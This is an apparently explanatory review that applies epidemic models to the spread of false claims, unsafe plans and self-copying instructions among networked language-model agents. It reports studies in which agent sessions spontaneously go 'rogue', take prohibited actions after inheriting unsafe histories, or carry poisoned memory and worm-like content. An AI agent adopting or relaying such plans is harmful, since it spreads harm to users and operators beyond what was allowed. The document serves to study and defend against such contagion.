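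Let s, e, x and c be the probabilities that a given agent is susceptible, exposed, infectious or corrected. They change over time as follows:

ds/dt = −λs − vs + ωc

de/dt = λs − (σ + r)e

dx/dt = σe − γx

dc/dt = re + γx + vs − ωc

Each term that leaves one equation enters another, so the four probabilities always add up to 1. To calculate the agent's exposure rate λ, we multiply the rate at which each neighbour would expose the agent if infectious by the probability that the neighbour is infectious, and add up the results. This is a mean-field approximation because it treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent.

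If all agents are alike, the number that one infectious agent infects early on is

R0 = (number of agents it exposes) × ω/(v + ω) × σ/(σ + r)

The middle factor is the share of agents that are susceptible before the claim arrives, and the last is the share of exposed agents that adopt it. If an infectious agent exposes 2 others per round and γ is 0.2, it stays infectious for 5 rounds on average and exposes 10 agents. If agents reject the claim at twice the rate they adopt it, a third of those exposed become infectious. Without advance checks, R0 is 10 × 1/3, or 3.3. If advance checks happened at the same rate as agents lose corrections (v = ω), they would protect half the agents and lower R0 to 1.7. Doubling γ as well would halve the infectious period and lower R0 to 0.83, so the claim would die out.

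If no agent checks in advance, v is zero and the middle factor is 1 whatever the value of ω, so losing corrections doesn't make a new claim more likely to take off. It does help the claim persist, because corrected agents keep becoming susceptible again. If ω were zero, the outbreak would eventually run out of agents to infect, as it does in the SIR model.

In SEICS, an infectious agent can leave that state only by explicitly rejecting the claim. An agent that stops mentioning the claim because the conversation has moved on, or because the claim has left its context, doesn't fit any of the model's states. The experiment with Grok measured adoption and early rejection, but not later correction or the loss of a correction, because each agent answered only once, when it was first exposed.

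### Sessions that go wrong unprompted

In SEICS, someone has to introduce the false claim. Wu and colleagues model unsafe plans that can also arise during ordinary work, such as when an agent decides to obtain restricted answers instead of solving a problem. Their unit is a session, meaning one agent working on one job. The same language model can be "rogue" in one session and behave well in another running at the same time.

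A session is susceptible while its context is clean. It becomes exposed when it receives part of an unsafe plan, and infected once it proposes or carries out a harmful step. It can also go directly from susceptible to infected, which is how the first case arises. A recovered session has returned to safe behaviour or been contained from outside, and it can become susceptible again.

If each decision has a small chance p₀ of producing a first case, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one among M decisions is

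1 − (1 − p₀)^M

If 10,000 decisions are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a first case, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Adding the individual chances gives 100%, which is too high because some batches of 10,000 decisions contain two or more first cases and others contain none. Adding works well only when the total is small. For 100 decisions it gives 1%, very close to the exact answer. Independence is doubtful, though, because sessions often share a prompt or a model version. Failures may then come in clusters, with long periods between them.

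After the first case, R0 is again the number of handoffs times the chance of adoption. With 3 handoffs and a 40% chance, it is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the plan can spread widely. But there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that none of the three recipients adopts it, and if every infected session makes exactly three handoffs, about 56% of outbreaks eventually die out.

When R0 is below 1, every outbreak ends and we can work out its average size. With R0 = 0.8, the first session infects 0.8 others on average, these infect 0.64, and so on:

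1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

The expected cascade is therefore 5 sessions, including the first. With an average of one first case per 10,000 decisions, there would be 5 rogue sessions over the same number of decisions. Halving the chance of a first case would reduce this to 2.5. Halving the chance of adoption would reduce it more, because R0 would fall to 0.4 and the average cascade to 1.7 sessions. A safety programme that only makes spontaneous failures rarer does not change R0.

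### The next-generation matrix

A single R0 is enough if all sessions are alike. If they run on different models, some may be more easily infected and others may pass plans on more often. Wu and colleagues handle this with a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology that SEICS also uses. It shows how many sessions of each type one infected session of a given type will infect. Each entry is the number of handoffs from one type to the other during an infection, multiplied by the average chance that the recipient adopts the plan.

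Here is an invented example with two models, X and Y:

| | Infected by one X session | Infected by one Y session |
|---|---|---|
| New X sessions | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New Y sessions | 2.0 | 0.2 |

An infected X session infects 2.2 others, and an infected Y session infects 0.7. To find out whether the plan spreads, we look for a mix of infected sessions that keeps its proportions from one generation to the next. One X and two Y sessions work, because together they infect 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 X sessions and 2.0 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4 Y sessions, which is the same mix 1.2 times larger. This growth factor is R0, the spectral radius of the matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues).

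In this example, a company that tested X sessions only with X sessions, and Y sessions only with Y sessions, would find a reproduction number of 0.2 for each model. It might reasonably conclude that neither model posed a risk, although together they can sustain an outbreak.

### What the rogue-state study measured

Wu and colleagues measured much less than their model needs. The harm rates given earlier, 0 to 5% on ordinary tasks and 40 to 95% after an unsafe history, come from 20 scenarios with one run each. Three of the four main set-ups had no failures on ordinary tasks, but zero failures in 20 tries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks from one that fails once in 10.

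The rates after an unsafe history are a better guide to adoption, although they leave out agents that would have passed the plan on without executing it. The study did not measure how often sessions hand work to one another or how quickly they recover. Without these numbers, nobody can fill in the next-generation matrix or calculate R0. The researchers state that they observed no multi-step outbreak.

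The absence of harm is a poor measure of resistance, as a further test shows. The researchers shortened the unsafe history so that agents inherited roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took no prohibited action in any of these 60 runs, compared with 85% after the full history, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

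GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of its 60 runs and completed the task safely in only 14 (23%). Some of the other 40 may have been sensible refusals, but they should not all be counted as resistance or recovery just because they did no harm. All six harmful runs were among the 22 in which the shortened history ended with a complete tool command; in the other 38, the history broke off mid-text. The cut-off points were not randomised, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds up, a short history with a complete command could be more infectious than a longer one without one.

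### Correction, forgetting and reset

Recovery matters as much as adoption, because halving γ doubles R0. Its timing depends on how agents recover. In *Agent Smith*, agents recover by forgetting. Once an agent's store of ten images is full, each new image pushes out the oldest. An agent adds an image only when it is the one answering in a chat, which happens about every other round, so an image lasts for about 20 rounds. The simplest epidemic model would use a constant γ of 1/20. This matches the average duration, but it implies that 34% of carriers lose the image within eight rounds, when none can.

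Agents can also forget deliberately, though this can make them less accurate. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tests a defence that weakens stored memories to disarm the harmful ones, then gradually restores those that seem harmless. On one agent system, EHRAgent, accuracy was 85% with the best setting and 67% when the defence restored nothing. Attacks succeeded equally often in both cases, so restoring nothing lowered accuracy without improving safety. The study's "recovery rate" is the rate at which harmless memories return, and is unrelated to the recovery rate γ in epidemic models. *Cowpox* (2025) instead replaces the harmful item in memory with a harmless one designed to be retrieved in its place.

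An agent can also recover when its operators reset it. *AgentWorm* (2026) models self-copying instructions that agents never removed by themselves in its tests, so recovery depends on operators. The model assumes that operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. This recovery rate, γ, depends on how attentive the operators are and would differ for another team. To work, a reset must also clear the content from everything the agent will read again. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, every agent lost its conversation after each session, but the content survived because agents had copied it into their files.

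The SIS model suits recovery by forgetting or reset, because neither protects an agent from reinfection. A corrected agent stays protected as long as it keeps the evidence, which is closer to SIR. A reset can make a corrected agent susceptible again, because wiping its memory also removes the correction.

A model with only one recovery parameter can't represent these differences. Xie and colleagues combine forgetting, self-correction and outside checks in a single rate, which they estimate at between 0 and 0.025 per round by fitting the codeword runs. This low rate mostly shows that agents kept repeating a meaningless string for up to five rounds. It isn't evidence that agents rarely correct errors, because a random codeword is neither true nor false. The researchers also counted every agent as infected for the rest of a run once all five had repeated the codeword, which ruled out any later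 recovery.

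## What do the models predict for fully connected and sparse networks?

The models predict that harmful content spreads most easily in a fully connected network if every extra link adds exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, the number of links doesn't affect whether an outbreak starts. The models replace the random mixing of the SIR model with a communication graph. The mathematics covers any content that has the same chance of transmission at every exposure, but the two papers that apply it to agents, one by Xie and colleagues and one by Niu and colleagues, are mainly about false claims.

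### From a single exposure to a threshold

Xie and colleagues start with one agent, i, and work out how likely it is to pick up a false claim in the next round. Let s_i be the probability that agent i carries the claim now. Suppose it reads agent j, which carries the claim with probability s_j. One exposure infects the reader with probability p, so this link infects agent i with probability p·s_j and fails to with probability 1 − p·s_j. If the links act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

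f_i = 1 − ∏ (1 − p·a_ij·s_j)

where the product runs over all agents j, and a_ij is the entry of the matrix A for the link from agent j to agent i. An infected agent also recovers with probability γ, which gives

s_i(t+1) = (1 − γ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·f_i(t)

The first term covers agents that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that acquired it. Like the SEICS equations, this one is a mean-field approximation.

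Early in an outbreak, every s_i is small. The factor 1 − s_i is then close to 1, and the chance that at least one link succeeds is close to the sum of the links' separate chances. For example, if an agent reads five others that each have a 10% chance of carrying the claim, and p is 0.1, the exact chance is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% and the sum is 5%. With these two simplifications, the equations for all agents become

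s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − γ)I + pA]·s(t)

where s is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

What remains is to find how fast this grows. As with the X and Y sessions in the previous section, we look for a pattern that keeps its proportions from one round to the next. Multiplying by A scales the dominant pattern by the spectral radius, ρ(A), so each round multiplies the infection by 1 − γ + p·ρ(A). This is greater than 1 when

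p·ρ(A) > γ

With random mixing, the condition for growth was β > γ, where β was p times the number of contacts per round. On a network, ρ(A) replaces that number, and p·ρ(A)/γ replaces R0.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that, for a wide family of epidemic models on networks where every link runs both ways, the shape of the network affects the threshold only through the largest eigenvalue of A. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (Caiza, Qin and Paré, 2026) explains that above the threshold, the infection persists in the SIS model but eventually dies out in the SIR model, just as with random mixing.

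The criterion is of little use when agents hardly ever recover. The highest γ that Xie and colleagues fitted to their codeword was 0.025. At that value, even a ring in which each agent reads two others would be above the threshold if p were more than 0.0125. Almost any network with two-way links would then count as dangerous, and it would be more useful to ask how quickly the content spreads. The ratio p·ρ(A)/γ also becomes very large as γ approaches zero, so the researchers prefer to check whether p·ρ(A) exceeds γ. They describe the ratio as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

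### Six agents in four networks

Suppose six agents have a transmission probability p of 0.1 and a recovery probability γ of 0.3. Growth requires 0.1 × ρ(A) > 0.3, so the spectral radius ρ(A) must be above 3.

| Network | Spectral radius | p·ρ(A) | Early change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: everyone reads everyone | 5 | 0.50 | +20% |
| Degree-four ring: two nearest on each side | 4 | 0.40 | +10% |
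| Star: one hub linked to five others | 2.24 | 0.22 | −8% |
| Cycle: one nearest on each side | 2 | 0.20 | −10% |

The complete graph and the degree-four ring lie above the threshold, and the star and the cycle lie below it.

When all agents have the same number of links, k, the spectral radius ρ(A) is k, because agents that are equally likely to be infected each receive k times that probability from their neighbours. In the star, we can give the hub a weight of √5 and the other five agents a weight of 1. The hub then receives a total of 5 from its neighbours, and each of the others receives √5 from the hub. In both cases, the amount received is √5 times the agent's own weight, so ρ(A) = √5, or about 2.24.

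For a network of two-way links, *Spectral properties of complex networks* (2018) gives rough bounds on the spectral radius that don't require this calculation. The spectral radius lies between the average and the largest number of links per agent, which are 1.67 and 5 for the star. The average alone can therefore be misleading when one agent has many more links than the rest.

With reinfection allowed, the full equations settle at about 36% of agents infected in the complete graph and 22% in the degree-four ring, so early growth doesn't mean that all six agents end up infected. In a group of six, 22% is only 1.3 agents, and a couple of recoveries in the same round would end the outbreak. Even in the complete graph, the first infected agent has a 30% chance of recovering before it infects anybody. In the cycle, which is below the threshold, it still has a 44% chance of infecting at least one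 other agent before recovering.

### How far off the threshold is

The threshold is conservative because the simplified equation never underestimates the average number of infections. The equation adds the chances that each exposure succeeds, and this sum is never less than the chance that at least one does. It also counts exposures of agents that already have the content. If the content dies out in the simplified equation, it also dies out in the original random process, provided that p and γ are right. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) gives a matching result for SIS and SIR models in continuous time, including on networks with one-way links.

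The mean-field error can be large for sparse networks. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, studied large random networks in which every node has three neighbours. The mean-field calculation predicts that an infection will persist once the infection rate per link exceeds a third of the recovery rate, but in simulations it had to reach about 0.545 times the recovery rate.

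This happens because neighbours' states are not independent. An agent that has just caught a claim is linked to the agent that passed it on, and repeating the claim to that agent has no effect. Modelling pairs of neighbours together accounts for most of this dependence and raises the predicted threshold from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), or from 0.33 to 0.5 when each agent has three neighbours. The difference shrinks as the number of links rises. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, found a simulated threshold close to 1/9 with ten links per node, where the mean-field prediction was 1/10.

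Among the six-agent networks, the correction matters most for the degree-four ring. Its ratio p/γ is 0.33, which is above the mean-field threshold of 1/4 but equal to the corrected threshold of 1/3. The complete graph stays above its corrected threshold of 1/4. These corrections come from large random networks in continuous time, so they are only a rough guide to six agents taking turns. Still, they suggest that the mean-field threshold overstates the risk in moderately sparse networks.

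### Why a one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. The chain's spectral radius is 0 at any length, so the criterion never predicts growth. But when Xie and colleagues planted their codeword in a chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents carried it at the end.

Counting the routes that the content could take shows how both can be true. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) expresses the expected number of infections from one case as a sum over all routes through the network. In the simplified model, a route with n links contributes (p/γ)ⁿ. In a chain of five agents, the longest route has four links, so the sum has only a few terms. For the same reason, A⁵ contains only zeros, which is possible only if all the eigenvalues of A are zero.

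In a network with loops, content can return to agents that have already had it, so routes can be any length. The number of routes with n links grows roughly in proportion to ρ(A)ⁿ, so their total contribution grows or shrinks like (p·ρ(A)/γ)ⁿ. The sum over all n is finite below the threshold and infinite above it. The spectral radius therefore measures whether the content can keep spreading, not how many agents it reaches in the first few rounds.

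A chain can do badly on the second question. Suppose each agent has one chance to pass a false claim to the next, and succeeds 90% of the time. In a chain of five, the expected number of infected agents is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1, and the claim has a 66% chance of reaching the last agent. If that agent writes the final report, the claim can reach the reader even though the outbreak couldn't have continued indefinitely.

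Adding one link to the chain can change whether content can grow. If the last agent's output goes back to the first, as it might when a reviewer returns work to a planner, the chain becomes a loop with a spectral radius of 1, and content can grow if p is greater than γ. A link that runs forwards, such as from the second agent to the fourth, gives the content a shortcut but leaves the spectral radius at 0.

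### Hubs and joined teams

The star has a higher spectral radius than the cycle, even though it has five links and the cycle has six. A hub lowers the threshold because it can infect many agents, any of which can infect it again after it recovers. For a star with m agents around the hub, the spectral radius is √m. With 100 agents around the hub, it is 10, while a cycle of the same size still has a spectral radius of 2. At p = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, a star crosses the threshold once it has more than nine agents around the hub, but a cycle of any size stays below it.

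Hubs have this effect inside larger networks too. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) showed that in the SIS model, the largest hub can sustain an infection by itself and keep spreading it to the rest of the network once the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate exceeds 1/√k_max, where k_max is the hub's number of links. Content can therefore be less infectious and still persist if the largest hub has more links.

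As with the ring, the predicted threshold is too low. In simulations by Ferreira and colleagues, the threshold for a star was about 1.5 times the predicted value, which would move the crossing point in the example from 10 agents around the hub to about 21. Crossing the threshold also doesn't necessarily cause an outbreak across the whole network. In simulations in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013), the infection stayed with the hub and its neighbours when the infection rate was at the hub's own threshold. In a company's agent network, a manager agent and its workers might repeat a false claim to one another while other teams rarely hear it.

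The effect also depends on the hub both reading many agents and being read by many. In *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, Müller and Metz (2025) analysed very large random networks of one-way links, in which the number of agents an agent reads is independent of the number that read it. In these networks, the mean-field threshold depends only on the average number of links. With an average of four, the infection can persist once p/γ exceeds 1/4, whether the links are spread evenly or concentrated on a few agents. An agent that broadcasts to hundreds but reads only two others will seldom catch anything to broadcast. But if it starts with a false claim, it can mislead a large share of its audience in one round, just as a chain can carry content a long way without sustaining it.

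Connecting two teams can matter as much as adding a hub. Hoang and Nguyen (2026) prove in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* that no part of a network with two-way links has a larger spectral radius than the whole. So if the whole network is below the threshold, every team within it is too. But a network can be above the threshold even when none of its teams is. With the same p and γ as before, a fully connected team of four has a spectral radius of 3, which is exactly at the threshold. Adding a single two-way link between two such teams raises the spectral radius to 3.3, so the combined network is above the threshold.

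Their analysis of contacts among 369 residents of Haslemere, a town in England, gives a more realistic case. They divided the residents into eight communities. In isolation, the most vulnerable community could sustain an infection once the ratio of infection to recovery reached 0.20, and the least vulnerable could once it reached 0.39. The whole network could sustain one at 0.16. A disease with a ratio of 0.18 would therefore die out in every community if the communities were separate, but could persist if they were connected. An operator who tested teams of agents one at a time could likewise miss the risk of connecting them.

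### Fixed exposure per link or a fixed budget per sender

The models so far assume that an agent with more readers exposes more agents. This is reasonable for a group chat, where one message enters everybody's context. But an agent that can send only ten private messages has to divide them, for example by sending all ten to one agent or one to each of ten agents. Niu and colleagues show that the effect of network density depends on whether agents broadcast to all their readers or divide a limited number of messages among them.

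Let q be the chance that an exposure turns an agent into a spreader, which is the product of the last two factors in the SEICS formula for R0. Under the first rule, an infected agent produces an average of h exposures over each of its links before it recovers. The matrix of expected new infections is q·h·A. Multiplying a matrix by a number multiplies its eigenvalues by the same number, so

R0 = q·h·ρ(A)

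If every agent has k links, R0 is q·h·k, so doubling k doubles R0. In any network, adding a link never lowers the spectral radius, and it always raises the radius if the network is connected and its links are two-way.

Under the second rule, an infected agent produces b exposures in total and divides them equally among its readers. With k readers, each gets b/k. However many readers there are, the exposures add up to b and cause q·b new infections on average. This is true of every infected agent, so the expected total in each generation is q·b times the total in the one before, whichever agents are infected. Hence

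R0 = q·b

The formula no longer depends on the network. The proof requires every agent to have at least one reader, so it excludes a one-way chain, where the last agent has no reader to use its budget on. It doesn't require the links to run both ways or the agents to have equal numbers of readers.

In a network of six agents, each agent has two readers if the network is a cycle and five if it is a complete graph. If each link causes a third of an infection on average, R0 is 0.67 in the cycle and 1.67 in the complete graph. If each sender's whole budget causes 1.2 infections on average, R0 is 1.2 in both, which works out to 0.6 infections per reader in the cycle and 0.24 in the complete graph. Hubs also lose their advantage in this second case, because they divide their budget among more readers.

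Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009), in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, had already found both results for diseases. In their model, if infected individuals contact all their neighbours in each step, an infection can persist when p exceeds γ/ρ(A). If they contact only one per step, p must exceed γ, regardless of the network's structure.

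They also covered the range between these extremes, which probably describes many agents better. Suppose an infected agent makes five contacts per round, each with a reader chosen at random, so it may contact the same reader more than once. With k readers, it reaches k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)⁵] different ones on average. In a network where every agent has k links, this number replaces ρ(A) in the threshold.

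| Readers per agent | Different readers reached per round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 4.7 |

A denser network raises the risk only until the budget is used up, so going from two readers to five raises it considerably, while going from ten to thirty adds little.

For language-model agents, the limit may come from the reader, which has limited room in its context. In the Reddit experiment, a hostile message had less effect on each later reply in branching threads, where it was one message among many. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among the agents it reads, the exposures it receives add up to the same total however many agents it reads. If all agents are then equally likely to be infected, each one receives the same exposure, and R0 is again q times the fixed total. A group chat could therefore follow the first rule while the conversation is short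 and behave more like a fixed budget once it is long. Niu and colleagues kept the exposure per link fixed in their six-agent experiment with Grok, which the next section covers.

### How many links accuracy requires

Links between agents can carry false claims, but one reason not to remove most of them is that agents also use them to compare answers and correct their mistakes. Niu and colleagues set a minimum number of links based on how many opinions an agent needs to be accurate when no agent is spreading a false claim.

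The example has 32 agents, each with a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. Each agent adopts the majority answer among itself and all its neighbours, choosing at random if there is a tie. The target is 90% accuracy.

| Neighbours | Votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
| 12 | 13 | 87.1% |
| 14 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |
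| 31 | 32 | 95.8% |

An agent needs at least 16 neighbours. Having 15 is no better than having 14, because the extra vote can only create ties or break up majorities of one, and these effects cancel out.

The researchers assume 0.12 exposures per link over an infected agent's lifetime. If every agent has k links, R0 is 0.12 × q × k. R0 must be below 1 to prevent sustained spread, which sets a maximum that can be compared with the minimum for accuracy.

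| Chance of adoption, q | R0 with 16 links | Most links with R0 below 1 | Networks that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 | 16 to 31 links per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 links per agent |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | None |

When agents are hard to mislead, even the complete graph is safe, so the network can be designed for accuracy alone. At q = 1/3, a range of medium-density networks are both accurate and safe. At q = 2/3, any network with enough links to be accurate also has enough for an outbreak.

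Giving some agents more links than others can't lower R0 below the value in the table, where every agent has exactly 16. If every agent has at least 16 links, the average is at least 16, and in a network of two-way links the spectral radius can't be lower than the average. The impossible case becomes possible once q falls below 1/(0.12 × 16), or about 0.52. Getting agents to check more claims before repeating them could lower q that far without changing the network.

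In the last row, marked "None", q = 2/3 and the largest safe number of links is 12, which gives an accuracy of 87%. That is only three points below the target, and many operators would accept it in return for stopping outbreaks. The numbers are illustrative, so the example shows that such a conflict can exist, but not where it would occur in a real system.

The weakest assumption is that the agents err independently. Agents running the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. In the extreme case where they always agree, 17 votes are no more accurate than one, and adding links cannot raise accuracy above 65%. Extra links would still add a risk of contagion, which would strengthen the case for sparse networks. Agents that run on different models or have read different documents would err more independently.

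A fixed budget stops R0 from rising with the number of links, but it may not remove the conflict, because the accuracy figures for dense networks are then probably too high. The accuracy calculation gives every neighbour a full vote, however many there are. But an agent that has to weaken each message to reach more readers will probably weaken its honest answers along with any false ones.

### Outbreaks in 21,000 simulated runs

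Niu and colleagues then simulated outbreaks of a false claim in ring networks of 32 agents. The agents moved at random between the four SEICS states at set rates, without using language models. Corrected agents lost their correction at a tenth of the rate at which infectious agents recovered. The team tried seven numbers of links per agent, from 8 to 30, with three values of q and both communication rules, and ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times. A run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infectious at some point.

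| Rule | q | Links per agent | R0 | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed budget per sender | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

With fixed exposure per link, denser networks had more outbreaks, as predicted, but there was no sharp change at R0 = 1. Nearly one run in twenty infected seven agents by chance when R0 was below 1, and two runs in five died out when it was well above 1.

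We should expect about this many outbreaks to fizzle, because in this model the time an agent stays infectious varies a great deal, and many agents recover before they infect anyone. In a large population, an outbreak that starts from one infectious agent has a 1 − 1/R0 chance of taking off, which is 58% for an R0 of 2.4 and 17% for an R0 of 1.2. The simulated figures for 30 links are close to these, at 58.4% and 19.6%. For a small network, R0 is therefore more useful as a guide to the odds of an outbreak than as a cutoff between safe and unsafe.

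Under the fixed budget, R0 was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak varied between 15.8% and 28.2%. With 500 runs per combination, each figure is uncertain by only three or four percentage points, so chance can't easily explain a gap of more than 12. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the first few infections, when every other agent is susceptible. The outbreak count also depends on what happens as the claim reaches its fifth, sixth and seventh agents.

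Wasted exposures, which make mean-field thresholds too low, are probably part of the explanation. In a network with eight links per agent, an infected agent uses an eighth of its budget on the neighbour that infected it. With 30 links, it uses only a thirtieth. This alone would reduce an R0 of 1.2 to 1.05 in the first network and 1.16 in the second. In a ring, an agent's neighbours are also largely one another's neighbours, so several infected agents often use their budgets on the same few targets. Both effects would make outbreaks rarer in sparse rings even when every sender has the same budget. If infecting an agent takes several exposures, however, the overlap could help the content spread.

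## What happens when real agents are connected in different ways?

Adding links between agents makes harmful content spread further in some experiments and less far in others. The result seems to depend on what else the links carry. Extra links do harm if they only bring an agent more copies of a false claim, but they can help if they also bring healthy messages that compete with it. The experiments agree more closely that harmful content usually has more effect when it starts at a well-connected agent.

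### A false answer among six agents

Niu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the epidemic models, using six Grok 4.3 agents, one of which gave a false answer. They wrote 36 questions about fictional situations and ran each on a cycle, a degree-four ring and a complete graph. For 12 questions, they followed the false answer until it stopped spreading. For the other 24, they counted only how many of the first agent's neighbours adopted it.

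| Network | Neighbours of the first agent | Neighbours that adopted the answer | Share of neighbours | Final share of the other five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Degree-four ring | 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first generation of infections grew in proportion to the number of links, as the models predict when exposure per link is fixed. A third of the neighbours adopted the answer in every network, so the increase came entirely from having more neighbours. The final reach rose from the first network to the second but did not rise further.

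The false answer stopped spreading because only two of the six agents could adopt it, those whose private sources were less reliable than the false report. The first agent was sometimes one of these two, so on average only 1.67 of the other five, or a third, were susceptible. In the complete graph, the false answer reached all the susceptible agents in one step. In the degree-four ring it sometimes needed a second step, and in the cycle resistant agents often blocked it.

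If the two susceptible agents are neighbors in the cycle, we can calculate every number in the table without a language model. For example, the final reach in the cycle depends on where the first agent is. If it is next to the pair, it infects one of them, which infects the other. If it belongs to the pair, it infects its partner. If it is one of the two agents further away, it infects nobody. The average over the six positions is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1 of the other five agents, or 0.200.

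Niu and colleagues call the experiment a "controlled instruction-following test" because the result followed from the rule about which source to trust and from how the agents were arranged in the network. The test confirms that more links mean more infections if every exposure has the same effect. It could not have shown any benefit of hearing from more neighbours, because agents that kept the correct answer passed nothing on.

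### One wrong agent in a chain or a dense network

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested networks in which healthy agents also spoke, and found that denser networks still did worse. Six agents running GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong too. They started with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The wrong agent's effect was largest in the fully connected network and up to 19% smaller in the chain.

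The 19% is the difference in a weighted score, not in the rate of wrong answers. For each agent, the researchers divided the share of final answers it flipped by the square root of its number of links, then averaged the results. In the full network each agent has five links, so its weight is 1/√5 = 0.45. In the chain the average weight is 0.80. If all agents are equally likely to flip the answer, a 19% lower score means that the chain's flip rate is 0.81 × 0.45/0.80 = 0.45 times the full network's. The weighting may therefore hide most of the chain's advantage.

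The chain also blocked good information. When Shen and colleagues gave one agent the right answer to questions that the group had got wrong, the score was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at medium density, the compromise that the calculation with 32 voting agents suggested. The spectral radius can't explain these differences, because it was zero in every network. The agents answered in a fixed order and read only the answers given before theirs, so the networks had no loops.

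In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for biased judgements. Five agents read the same facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' responses with a fixed verdict, "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and a sexist justification. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

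With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's response in a chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. In a fully connected network, replacing four of the five agents' responses changed only 12% of later decisions. The figure was 10% in a mesh, where each agent read three others. Chains and cycles were also generally more sensitive to replaced responses with the other Qwen and Gemma models.

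However, agents can change their decisions without adopting the bias. Qwen3-8B clearly moved towards the bias, but in chains and cycles Gemma-4-12B changed its decisions in no consistent direction and Gemma-4-26B moved away from the bias. Random responses, used as a control, also changed Qwen3-8B's decisions in no consistent direction. An epidemic model should count only agents that adopted the bias as infected, so the total number of changed decisions overstates contagion.

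The two studies' results differ partly because they used different procedures as well as different graphs. In Chataigner and colleagues' dense networks, every agent decided independently before hearing from the others, then revised its decision twice, and a majority vote settled the outcome. In their chain, each agent decided once, after reading its predecessor's response, and the last agent's decision was final. In Shen and colleagues' study, agents read earlier answers before giving their own, even in dense networks. Their wrong agent was also instructed to be wrong, whereas Chataigner and colleagues' biased agent went back to normal after one response.

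Forming an independent opinion first seems to protect agents somewhat from bias. In the fully connected network, agents that had made a decision before the researchers replaced a response were less likely to keep the bias afterwards. Neither study compared a chain with a dense network while giving agents in both the same opportunity to form a first opinion, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two networks this explains.

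### Rumours among a hundred agents

Results from larger networks give some support to the idea that dense connections can protect agents. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2025), agents running GPT-4o mini played users of a social network. The researchers planted four false rumours, including that a living dinosaur had turned up in Yellowstone and that three ales a day can heal cancer. In each of 500 steps, one agent read the posts it could see, wrote a new post for its friends and stated how much it believed each rumour.

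The rumours spread furthest in a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few shortcuts. This network had 100 agents with four friends each, and up to half the agents came to believe a rumour. The rumours spread least in a network of 168 agents based on real Facebook friendships, where the average agent had about 20 friends. Two artificial networks with about eight friends per agent fell in between.

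Both networks had 500 posts, but each post had more readers in the Facebook network. An agent there received about 500 × 19.7/168 = 59 posts, compared with 500 × 4/100 = 20 in the small-world network, yet agents in the Facebook network believed fewer rumours. Hu and colleagues suggest that seeing a wider range of posts made agents more resistant, which fits the weaker effect of one insult in branching Reddit threads. They also suggest that friends in tight clusters resist rumours together. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the networks differed in clustering and size as well as density.

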